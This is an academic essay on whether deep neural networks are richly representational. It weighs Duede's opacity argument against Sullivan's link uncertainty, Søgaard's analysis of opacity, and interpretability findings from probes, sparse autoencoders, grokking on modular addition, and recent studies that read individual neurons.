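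Duede writes that opacity blocks a "full assessment", and the word "full" matters, because people might learn about some components and not others. Say that a network has $N$ components, that researchers have shown $k$ of them to have a meaning in terms of the target, and that they have shown $m$ of them to have none. The share $r$ of components with a meaning then lies somewhere in the range

$$\frac{k}{N} \;\le\; r \;\le\; 1 - \frac{m}{N}$$

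Under complete opacity, $k$ and $m$ are both zero, so $r$ could be anything from 0 to 1. If researchers interpret 5% of the components and show that another 10% are meaningless, $r$ could be anything from 0.05 to 0.9. To call the network richly representational on direct evidence alone, they would have to raise the lower limit above one half.

It is much harder to raise $m$ than $k$. One good match is enough to give a unit a meaning, but to show that a unit has none, somebody would have to exclude every feature of the target it might correspond to, including features that nobody has thought of. (The result also depends on what one counts. A layer of 1,000 units that feeds another layer of 1,000 contains a million weights, so a network could have readable units and still have almost entirely unreadable components.)

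### A bridge from workings to meaning

Creel's levels of transparency are about how a system works, whereas rich representation is about what its parts stand for. A person can know one without the other. Someone who found the lattice gas program without its documentation could know its rule and how every line of code carries it out, and still think it was a game. Conversely, people know what the weather network's input units stand for without knowing anything about how it works.

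So the premises that link transparency to assessment need a further claim to support them, one that Duede doesn't spell out. A reasonable version is:

Examining a network can reveal what a hidden component represents only to someone who knows what that component does in carrying out the network's rule.

There is a good case for this bridging premise. No instrument is attached to a hidden unit, nobody has stipulated what it means, and the loss contains no term for its meaning. Resemblance alone isn't enough either, since an ant that accidentally traces Churchill's face doesn't represent him. Suppose a unit's value rises and falls with the cloud cover, but its outgoing weights are all zero. The network would make the same forecasts without it, so it seems odd to count it as part of how the network represents the weather. If instruments, stipulation and bare resemblance can't give a hidden unit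 its meaning, the obvious remaining candidate is its role in the computation.

However, the premise is too strong. In the networks that compare two rooms, anyone who knows what the inputs are can see that the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ computes how much warmer the living room is. They don't need to know whether the whole network returns the temperature difference between the rooms or determines when to switch on the heating. The same is true of any unit in a first hidden layer, to the extent that its weighted sum is something a person can name. In later layers the formulas nest inside one another, and this way of reading them quickly stops being useful.

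A weaker premise seems right, namely that a person can tell what a hidden component represents only if they know what it computes and what the following layers do with the result. This premise is enough to establish the local block, since nobody normally has that knowledge for most of the units in a large network. But it doesn't establish the global block as Duede words it, because a person could have that knowledge about a particular unit without knowing the network's overall rule.

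Without the rule, people have no short list of features to look for, and they can't easily tell a real match from a coincidence. If a network has ten million units and each has a one-in-a-million chance of closely tracking the dew point by luck, about ten will. Somebody who knew that the rule involved the dew point, and roughly where, would have a reason to pick one of the ten. The global block is therefore easier to defend as a claim that the search is very hard than as a claim that nobody could succeed without knowing the rule.

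The argument requires only that transparency be necessary for direct assessment, and Duede's distinction between two kinds of interpretation helps explain why it isn't sufficient. A *model-directed* interpretation explains how a network arrives at its outputs and how it would behave if something changed. A *world-directed* interpretation draws conclusions about the target. For example, engineers can calculate how much the weather network's loss changes when they nudge each input. If the loss is more sensitive to pressure than to humidity, they have learned which readings this network's accuracy depends on, but not that pressure has more influence on tomorrow's temperature. On the bridging premise, direct assessment must begin with model-directed interpretation of hidden components, but that interpretation isn't enough to complete it.

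### How the two blocks depend on each other

Duede presents the local block as concerning *how* components relate to the target and the global block as concerning *whether* they do. But showing how a component relates to the target also shows that it does. For example, a researcher who demonstrates that the value 7.2 in a unit is the dew point has also shown that the unit relates to the atmosphere.

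The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose engineers switch off a unit and the forecasts get worse only on foggy days. They have some reason to think the unit has to do with fog, but they may have no idea what it contributes.

This matches the one-way dependence between structural and algorithmic transparency as Creel defines them. A defender of the argument therefore can't claim that the global block would remain if someone overcame the local one. In particular, they can't consistently grant that researchers have correctly interpreted some hidden units and also insist that nobody can tell whether any hidden units relate to the target.

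Even after researchers interpret a few components successfully, they could still doubt that *most* components have a meaning, as richness requires. They might be able to address that doubt without being able to state the network's rule. Suppose they pick 1,000 units at random from a network of ten million, and 900 of them have a clear meaning in terms of the weather. By the usual statistics of sampling, the share for all the units is probably between 88% and 92%. The researchers would then have good evidence from the components themselves that most units have a meaning. They would still have to show how the units' arrangement contributes to that meaning, which Duede's definition also requires.

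The sampling shortcut works only if single units have meanings. If meanings belong to groups of units instead, researchers would have to sample groups. Just 1,000 units form $2^{1000}$ possible groups, and it is unclear which of these they should sample from.

### Impossible in principle, or only in practice

Duede writes that it is "impossible" to evaluate directly how, or whether, the components relate to the target. As with Humphreys's essential opacity, this could mean impossible for anyone with any tools, or impossible with the time and methods people have.

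The in-principle reading would make the argument prove too much. Duede defines a fine-grained network as one for which it is possible *in principle* to assign an interpretation to a large proportion of the hidden units and weights. If opacity made any such assignment impossible in principle, no opaque network could be fine-grained. The argument would then prove that deep learning models aren't richly representational, which Duede says it doesn't. One could reply that people can assign the meanings in principle but can never check them by examination, though it is hard to see why that would be so. Duede also introduces opacity as frustrating interpretation "in practice", which favours the practical reading.

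Kieval also treats the size of networks as a practical obstacle. Reading out fifty million weights at one per second would take about nineteen months without a break, which is tedious, but human nature doesn't rule it out. However, a single hidden layer of 300 ReLU units with at least 300 inputs can have up to $2^{300}$ patterns of active and inactive units. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no future computer will list them all. But people don't always need the full list. They can understand the rule of the two-unit network for the rooms by thinking about which room is warmer, and a better method might do something similar for a large network.

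Kieval thinks networks are hard to read mainly because their layers of non-linear functions tangle features together, single units often respond to mixtures of unrelated features, and there are usually far more weights than the data has qualities for them to describe. Size matters less, since even a huge linear model can be read term by term.

Kieval's argument about mapping-based accounts raises a problem other than opacity. If Duede is right, the network may contain meanings that nobody can find. But if a component has a meaning only when modellers have set up a connection, even someone with a perfect view of the network's workings might find no meanings in it.

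If the argument is read as a practical claim, its premise that nobody has structural or algorithmic transparency depends on which tools people have and which networks they have applied them to. The premise could be true of a large network and false of a small one, or true in 2023 and false later.

### Sullivan's link uncertainty

Even if better methods removed both kinds of opacity, someone who knew everything about how a network works might still lack evidence that the world works the same way. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls this lack of evidence connecting a model to its target *link uncertainty*, and argues that it does more than opacity to stop scientists from understanding the world through deep learning.

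She starts with a model in which nothing is hidden. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. The coins stood for people of different races and the empty squares for vacant houses. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, Schelling moved it to the nearest empty square. He repeated this until no coin needed to move, and by then the board was segregated.

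Schelling's model showed how segregation could arise, but not why any real city was segregated, because when he published it there was no evidence that the preferences it assumed drive people's moves. Social scientists tested the idea years later and found limited support. Learning more about the path of a particular coin, or about the programming language of a later version, would not have helped explain real segregation. If the evidence had instead shown that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would have explained none of it, however transparent it was.

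Sullivan then compares three deep neural networks, which in her view are equally opaque:

| Network | Task | Evidence linking it to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | tell skin cancers from healthy moles in images | strong, since doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Deep Patient | predict diseases from hospital records | partial |
| Sexual orientation | tell from dating-site photographs whether people identify as gay or heterosexual | very weak, for claims about biological origins |

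Researchers trained Deep Patient on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested its predictions for 78 conditions on 76,214 patients. It was 15% more accurate than competing models but did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The researchers suspected that doctors screen for diabetes so routinely that knowing a patient was tested reveals little about them. Sullivan concludes that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, not only the course of disease.

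With five photographs of each person, the network for sexual orientation correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the network used many cultural features, such as grooming, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

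Sullivan infers that since the three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, something other than opacity must account for the difference. This is a good argument that link uncertainty matters, but it doesn't show that opacity doesn't, because a comparison that holds opacity fixed can't show what would happen if it changed. The third network suggests that reducing opacity would make a difference. If researchers could see that a unit responded to beards and not to the shape of the jaw, they would know much better which theories the network's success could support.

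She also compares networks to a climate model that needs to calculate factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A computer can do this in several ways, and climate scientists don't need to know which one it uses. But they know what a factorial is and can check the answer. Nobody has a comparable description of the function a trained network is supposed to compute, so the hidden detail isn't obviously harmless. Sullivan agrees that understanding is very limited if people know *only* a model's inputs and outputs. She thinks modellers avoid this extreme because they know how they trained the network and can test indirectly what it relies on, for instance by checking whether it uses the snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs. As Duede uses the terms, though, knowing the training procedure isn't the same as knowing the rule it produced.

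Sullivan and Duede are answering different questions, so both could be right. A doctor might learn something about skin cancer from the melanoma network even if most of its units had no meaning, or none that anyone could find. Sullivan's argument affects Duede's mainly by adding to what a direct assessment would need to succeed.

### The exchange with Shech and Tamir

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, argue that analysing a network's hidden layers directly can improve people's understanding of the target and reveal how the network organizes the relevant information. If they are right, Sullivan is too quick to look outside the network, and Duede underestimates how much people can learn from looking inside.

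Shech and Tamir begin by distinguishing two kinds of detail that a scientist can ignore. Some details, such as the colour of the ink on a map, make no difference to what the map represents. Shech and Tamir call this "implementation irrelevance". They use "functionally approximate irrelevance" for details that do make a difference to what the map represents, such as which places it connects, but that a particular user can still ignore.

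Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, replies that whether a detail of a model is relevant depends on what one wants to understand. A program that draws a map of the New York subway has to get the connections between stations right, but it doesn't matter whether it works them out as a diagram or in mathematical notation. The choice of programming language is the standard example of a detail that doesn't matter, but it becomes central for somebody studying how programs fail in use.

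This reply is less decisive for the question of rich representation than for Sullivan's question. Here we want to understand what the network's components mean, so by her own standard the details of how the network works are relevant.

Shech and Tamir also distinguish two ways the link between model and world can fail. In an empirical failure, evidence doesn't support the connection the model makes. In a representational failure, the data or the model doesn't properly represent the target. *Do Machine Learning Models Represent their Targets?* takes an example from their chapter, in which the developers of the melanoma network altered the colours of its training images, making the data less similar to real skin. Sullivan largely welcomes the distinction but doubts that changed colours must be a failure of representation, since a model may not need to resemble its target closely.

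The distinction is useful for Duede's argument because hidden units can fail in both ways. Schelling could declare that a coin stood for a person, so he needed evidence only for the claim that people behave like the coins. Nobody has declared what a hidden unit stands for, so researchers would need evidence that the unit tracks the dew point, and separate evidence that tomorrow's temperature depends on the dew point in the way the network's calculation implies. Only the first bears on whether the unit has a meaning. A network could be richly representational and still be wrong about the weather, as Thomson's model was wrong about the atom.

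The last disagreement concerns what a network helps people understand. Sullivan quotes Shech and Tamir's hypothesis that people come to understand the relationships between "features represented by the data", and that expecting causal explanations as well would be inappropriate. She accepts that this is sometimes true but objects that it makes the model the object of study, when scientists usually want to learn about the world. In her view, a network mostly suggests possible causes, which other research must test.

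Both sides see some value in knowing what happens inside the network. Sullivan agrees with Shech and Tamir that if several interpretation methods pick out the same features as important, scientists need to know less about how the network reached its result. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the more harm a mistake could do, the more transparency people should demand about a model's inferences, along with stricter testing from outside.

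A medical case that Sullivan discusses shows why transparency alone might not be enough. Researchers built an accurate neural network to estimate the risk that patients with pneumonia would die, partly to help plan treatment. It classified patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because of how hospitals already treated those patients. Suppose engineers could have read every component and found a unit that lowered the estimated risk whenever a patient had asthma. They would have known exactly what the unit did, but to find out that it reflected the treatment and not the disease, they would have had to ask someone who knew how the hospitals cared for people with asthma.

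## The view that the components can be read after all

Some researchers regard opacity as a gap in knowledge that better methods can close. They can accept most of Duede's argument, but they dispute the premise that nobody has structural or algorithmic transparency for a trained network, or at least the assumption that this will stay true.

### Søgaard on what makes a network opaque

The computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard asks which property of deep networks makes them opaque, and gives different answers for two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it produces its outputs from its inputs. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how its weights resulted from the training data. A doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray, or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms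 had cancer. Inference-opacity deprives us of the first kind of explanation, and training-opacity of the second. Søgaard counts both as forms of Creel's functional opacity, so inference-opacity is close to Duede's algorithmic opacity. He doesn't analyze structural opacity.

Other writers had blamed the opacity of networks on five properties: their size, continuous values, non-linearity, hidden units with no defined meaning, and learning from one small batch of data after another. To test a property, Søgaard adds it to a model that people find transparent, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if–else rules), and asks whether the model becomes opaque.

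Size alone produces inference-opacity. Nobody can follow a decision tree with a million nested conditions, even if each condition is trivial. Learning in batches produces training-opacity, even in a network with only two parameters, because thousands of examples adjust each parameter in an order nobody recorded. The other three properties produce neither kind of opacity. ReLU, for instance, works much like a simple tax system with a threshold.

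The result for undefined meaning bears most directly on representation. A hidden unit combines several inputs into one quantity, just as scientists use mass as shorthand for volume times density. A small decision tree with a node for mass is still easy to understand. If Søgaard is right, the fact that nobody assigned a meaning to a hidden unit doesn't by itself prevent people from understanding it.

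Søgaard also thinks that, in one sense, networks aren't opaque at all. A doctor whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows might diagnose sleep apnoea in another patient with bushy eyebrows. Someone would have to read her mind to find out whether the eyebrows influenced her, and she may not know herself. In a network, every step from input to output is explicit and could be printed out. The printout would be hard to understand only because there are so many steps.

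The remedy is to summarise the network with something smaller. A summary should agree with the original and also be short, and these aims conflict, as anyone who has had to summarise *The Lord of the Rings* on one page will know. In symbols, one looks for a summary $g$ of the network $f$ that minimises

$$D(f,g) + \lambda\,|g|$$

where $D$ measures how much the two disagree, $|g|$ is the size of the summary, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of brevity. Engineers can already remove 19 out of every 20 weights from some networks with only a small drop in performance. But a twentieth of a million weights is still 50,000.

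Kieval disagrees that size makes a model opaque, because people can read even a huge linear model term by term. The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding a model. Søgaard requires people to grasp why the whole model gives its outputs, whereas Kieval requires only that they can read each part. Reading the parts matters more for assessing rich representation. A decision tree with a million conditions about the weather would be inference-opaque, but each condition would still have a meaning.

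Søgaard's analysis removes neither of Duede's blocks, because a printout of every calculation contains no labels, but it suggests that people could in principle add them. One might object that the test examines each property separately, when the opacity could come from a combination of properties. Søgaard replies that the literature seems to contain no example of an inference-opaque small model, whatever its other properties.

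### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want to add the labels have three main methods. A *probe* is a small model that predicts some property of the target from a network's activations, which are the values its hidden units take for a given input. Suppose a meteorologist wants to know whether the weather network works out the dew point. She runs the network on several thousand past days, records the list of activations $h$ for each day, and fits a linear regression to the dew points measured at the station:

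$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

Then she tries the probe on days she had set aside. If it predicts their dew points well, the layer contains the dew point in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The meteorologist had to think of the dew point before probing for it, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Air temperature and humidity together almost determine the dew point, so a probe could find it in a layer that does little more than pass on those readings. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) also warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and other interpretation methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Running the same probe on an untrained network is a sensible precaution.

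*Interventions* test whether the network uses the information. The meteorologist runs the network up to a hidden layer, changes some activations, and lets the remaining layers finish the forecast. She can set a unit to zero, which researchers call ablation, or replace its value with the one from another day. She can also push the whole layer along a direction $v$ that she thinks stands for the dew point:

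$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. If the forecast changes as it would for moister air, she has evidence that the later layers use this direction as a representation of dew point.

Both methods need a candidate to test, and the right candidate may be a group of units. Researchers have long known of *polysemantic* neurons, hidden units that respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation has been *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* presented in 2022 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers. Under this explanation, a network with more concepts than neurons can represent each concept with its own pattern of activity across many neurons, so a single neuron takes part in several patterns.

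For example, two neurons whose values may be negative can carry three kinds of weather:

| Weather | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1 | 0 |
| Frost | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Thunder | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The two neurons' values together identify the kind of weather, although neither neuron stands for a single kind. The three patterns of values can be drawn as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more arrows than it has dimensions, with each pair nearly at right angles.

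A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes the activations $h$ of the original network, turns them into a long list of feature values $f$, most of which should be zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. In its standard form, training minimises

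$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises the use of many features at once. The directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the sum without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching $d_i$ to match. The trade-off is much the same as Søgaard's, with sparsity in place of brevity.

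In the weather example, an ideal autoencoder multiplies the activations by each of the three directions. On a foggy day this gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, and only the fog feature remains. If fog and frost come on the same day, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The autoencoder finds both features, but at half strength, so superposition works well only if concepts rarely occur together.

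The features come without names. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers usually characterise a feature by the passages that activate it most strongly and the output words it makes more likely. These descriptions can miss important differences. When researchers asked a language model for the colour of grass, they found two features that were both active on "green", had similar top passages and promoted similar words, but affected the model's behaviour differently.

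Even so, a reliable autoencoder would help with the local block by giving researchers a list of features they could sample and label, instead of an astronomical number of possible groups of units.

### The network that adds on a circle

The best-known complete success in reading a network's components comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studied small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The main network had one layer of attention, which combines information from different positions in the input, followed by 512 hidden neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others. It learned to add pairs it hadn't seen only after about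 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

The network's rule turns addition into rotation:

1. It places each input on a circle by storing the sine and cosine of an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It does this for several frequencies $k$, each of which arranges the 113 numbers around the circle in a different order.
2. It adds the angles of the two inputs. If these are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, school trigonometry gives $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and a similar identity gives the sine.
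3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is roughly a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies, and chooses the answer with the highest score.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum. The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 still scores 0.998, since eight steps go almost exactly once around the circle. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.99. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

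Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for the rule. The weights that encode the inputs were concentrated on six frequencies, five of which mattered later in the network. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. The predicted cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the output scores.

The researchers also intervened on the network. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70% (from an already tiny $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$). When they kept only the part of the hidden layer's activity that, according to the rule, the output didn't use, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

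This removed the algorithmic opacity Duede describes for that network, because people could state its rule. It also removed most of the structural opacity, because they could say what most of the parts contributed to the rule. At least 433 of the 512 hidden neurons (85%) had a meaning in terms of modular addition, well over the half that a richly representational network requires when measured by neuron count.

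Here the components led the researchers to the rule. One of the researchers first noticed surprising periodic patterns inside the network, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm. This reverses the order in the argument for the global block, which was that people need the rule before they can look for a mapping.

The task was unusually favourable, though. The target was a piece of mathematics with no hidden features, which mathematicians already knew how to describe with sines and cosines. The researchers could run all 12,769 inputs. The network was tiny and used a single mechanism, but analysing it still took a great deal of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues expected larger models to need automated methods. A meteorologist can run the network but has none of these other advantages.

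Later work extended and complicated the result. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that some networks add by averaging the positions of the two inputs on the circle instead of adding their angles, so two networks trained on the same task may need different readings. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) pointed out that researchers had confirmed what the hidden layer does in the averaging method only by listing its output for every input, and set out to explain how the layer does it. In Duede's terms, some structural opacity had remained after researchers knew the rule.

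McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, then argued that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to a set of numbers that includes the correct answer, and combining many such sets leaves only that answer. Their analysis covers networks with several layers, and the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

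By 2026 researchers could also explain much of the training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, and every neuron settled on a single frequency. They proved, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequencies compete within each neuron and that its random starting weights determine which one wins. This removes some of what Søgaard calls training-opacity, again in a very small network. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that other researchers have observed similar features in large language models doing arithmetic, which suggests the pattern isn't confined to small networks. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely shown how to track a mechanism as it forms during training.

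### Reading single neurons in large models

Until recently, most researchers expected single neurons in large models to be unreadable. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2023 Anthropic study of a small language model rated neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

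Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has changed his mind. In an informal essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. He presents this as a working hypothesis with two main parts.

In the part on images, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, which larger versions divided into particular kinds of car. If superposition were right, the smallest versions should have packed the most unrelated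 concepts into each neuron. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a story in MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's explanation that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape common to both.

In the part on language, Cammarata describes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which the positive and negative values of a neuron are treated separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many of the apparently unrelated jobs had developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

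These percentages depend on judgement. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so someone has to decide whether it has one function or several. Cammarata himself says that the exact number depends on such thresholds, and that the reason things share a neuron matters more.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran stricter tests in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has many groups of neurons called experts and uses only some of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they evaluated. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

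Random text is an easy comparison, so a description such as "mentions Colorado" could pass the test and still leave out much of what the neuron does. Simulation is a harder test. The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values the model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

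Cammarata's audits and the descriptions by Tigges and colleagues rely heavily on what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined what a neuron adds to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In a transformer, each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the *residual stream*, a running total that later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into words with a tool called the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens averages how small changes at a layer affect what comes later, over many positions in a text, which gives a single linear map for reading out the concepts at that layer.

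Shone and Dunlap tested three objections to reading neurons:

- **Neurons mix unrelated concepts.** A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.
- **Meanings change between layers.** When the researchers moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** It usually did take changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

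One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the older studies could have reached a different result. It adds "John" to the output both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the Gospel author John. Judged only by the inputs that activate it, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic, and an automated description based on those inputs didn't mention "John".

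The 1% and Cammarata's 90% support each other, but they can't be compared directly because one is a share of sampled cases and the other is a share of poles. The labels also have some practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

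The findings don't rule out superposition everywhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not in the MLP neurons. If so, both sides could be partly right.

Other researchers are less convinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needs per token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest,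 but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study hasn't yet tested the 90% claim.

The neuron findings would most weaken the local block, which depends on people not knowing what most components compute or what later layers do with the results. Cammarata's labels mostly describe what a neuron computes, and Shone and Dunlap's describe what it passes on. If both sets of labels are accurate, they give people much of the knowledge that the local block was supposed to prevent.

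They would also lift the global block as Duede words it, provided that the labels concern the target rather than just patterns in text or images. Researchers would know whether most neurons relate to the target, because they would know how those neurons relate to it. Yet none of these studies gives the overall rule by which a large model works, so the block would be lifted even though the algorithmic opacity that was supposed to cause it remained. All these studies also concern language or image models, so a meteorologist would have to repeat the work on a forecasting network.

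Labels for most neurons wouldn't quite establish rich representation either, because Duede also asks how the arrangement of the parts contributes to their meaning. Answering that for the largest Gemma model would mean explaining how about 286,000 neurons work together on a single token. Even with a correct label on every neuron, a reader could look up any part but not follow the whole, much like someone reading Søgaard's million-condition decision tree.

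## Views that do not look for meaning component by component

Researchers who label a network's neurons one at a time are looking for meaning in its individual parts. Some philosophers think this is unnecessary, because a network can represent its target even if its hidden units don't represent anything. Others doubt that the parts have any meaning.

### Networks as toy models

Sullivan compares networks with toy models, which are extremely simple and highly idealized but still refer to something in the world. It is unclear how people could learn about the world from such models. In Schelling's checkerboard model, for example, people can move to any vacant square at no cost and choose where to live based on a single preference, but no real city is like this.

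One could conclude that the board doesn't represent cities at all. Sullivan considers a parallel argument, which she calls the ML representation hypothesis, that opaque networks don't help people understand the world because they aren't similar to their targets and so fail to represent them.

She rejects this argument using Nguyen's interpretative view, on which a model represents its target if a suitable key turns facts about the model into true claims about the target. On Schelling's board, certain preferences inevitably lead to segregation. The key turns this into the weaker and less specific claim that a city whose residents have a weak preference about their neighbours' race is susceptible to segregation. This claim can be true even though no city resembles the board.

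Sullivan borrows another of Nguyen's examples, a photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted. It looks less like Obama than the ordinary photograph does, but anyone who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions from it. If the image stores each colour as a number from 0 to 255, the key is to subtract every number from 255, so a red value of 55 turns back into 200.

She treats the melanoma network the same way. It takes 299 by 299 pixel images as lists of numbers for red, green and blue. These lists don't look much like a mole, but with the right key they represent one.

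Shrinking an image, unlike inverting it, can't be fully undone with a key. A photograph of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels has nine million pixels and the shrunken version has 89,401, so each new pixel replaces about a hundred old ones, and the finest details of the mole are lost. This doesn't refute Sullivan, because a key has to produce true claims, but not every true claim. But it means the smaller image can still represent the mole, only less richly.

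Sullivan expects the key for the network's inner workings to have two steps. First, an interpretability method converts the weights into a list of features that mattered for a decision, such as differences in pigmentation. A second key turns "this network classified this mole as a melanoma because of its pigmentation" into "such differences in pigmentation may indicate melanoma". As with Schelling's board, the claim about the world is weaker than the fact about the model. Interpretability methods are themselves idealized models, so Sullivan suggests that networks may depend on idealization even more than toy models do.

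She finds other idealizations at every stage of building and using a network. For example, she says that a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, treats its inputs as causally independent even when some symptoms of a disease cause others. (Its hidden units can still combine inputs, as the unit that subtracts one room's temperature from another's does. But nothing in the design specifies how the inputs affect one another.)

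We can't tell from these idealizations how many of a network's components have a meaning. Schelling's board is highly idealized, but almost every part of it, including the empty squares, has a meaning in terms of the target. By Duede's measure, the board is therefore much closer to a linear regression than to the lattice gas. So comparing networks with toy models doesn't establish where networks belong on the scale of richness.

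Sullivan allows that some of a network's low-level parts may represent nothing, as long as people can turn high-level facts about the network into claims about the world. Opacity still matters on her view because people may not know the right key, the rule for turning those facts into claims. A network could represent skin cancer well even if doctors had no way to use what it represents.

The interpretative view also makes representation easy to achieve. With a sufficiently elaborate key, a salt shaker's height and weight could yield any number of truths about Madagascar, but all the information about Madagascar would come from the key. To rule out such cases, we would have to ask how people arrived at the key and what evidence supports the claims they derive with it. For networks, this brings back Sullivan's earlier worry about link uncertainty.

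Sullivan offers readers who reject the interpretative view a reply that doesn't rely on representation. Philosophers disagree about whether idealizations misrepresent the world in useful ways or don't represent it at all, but many agree that they can help people understand it. Sullivan proposes that networks fail to provide understanding when their idealizations fail, not simply because they are unlike their targets. The question is then which distortions do harm, rather than how richly a network represents its target. For example, a hospital could ask whether shrinking the images removed anything doctors need, without asking what any hidden unit stands for.

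### Models that represent only as a whole

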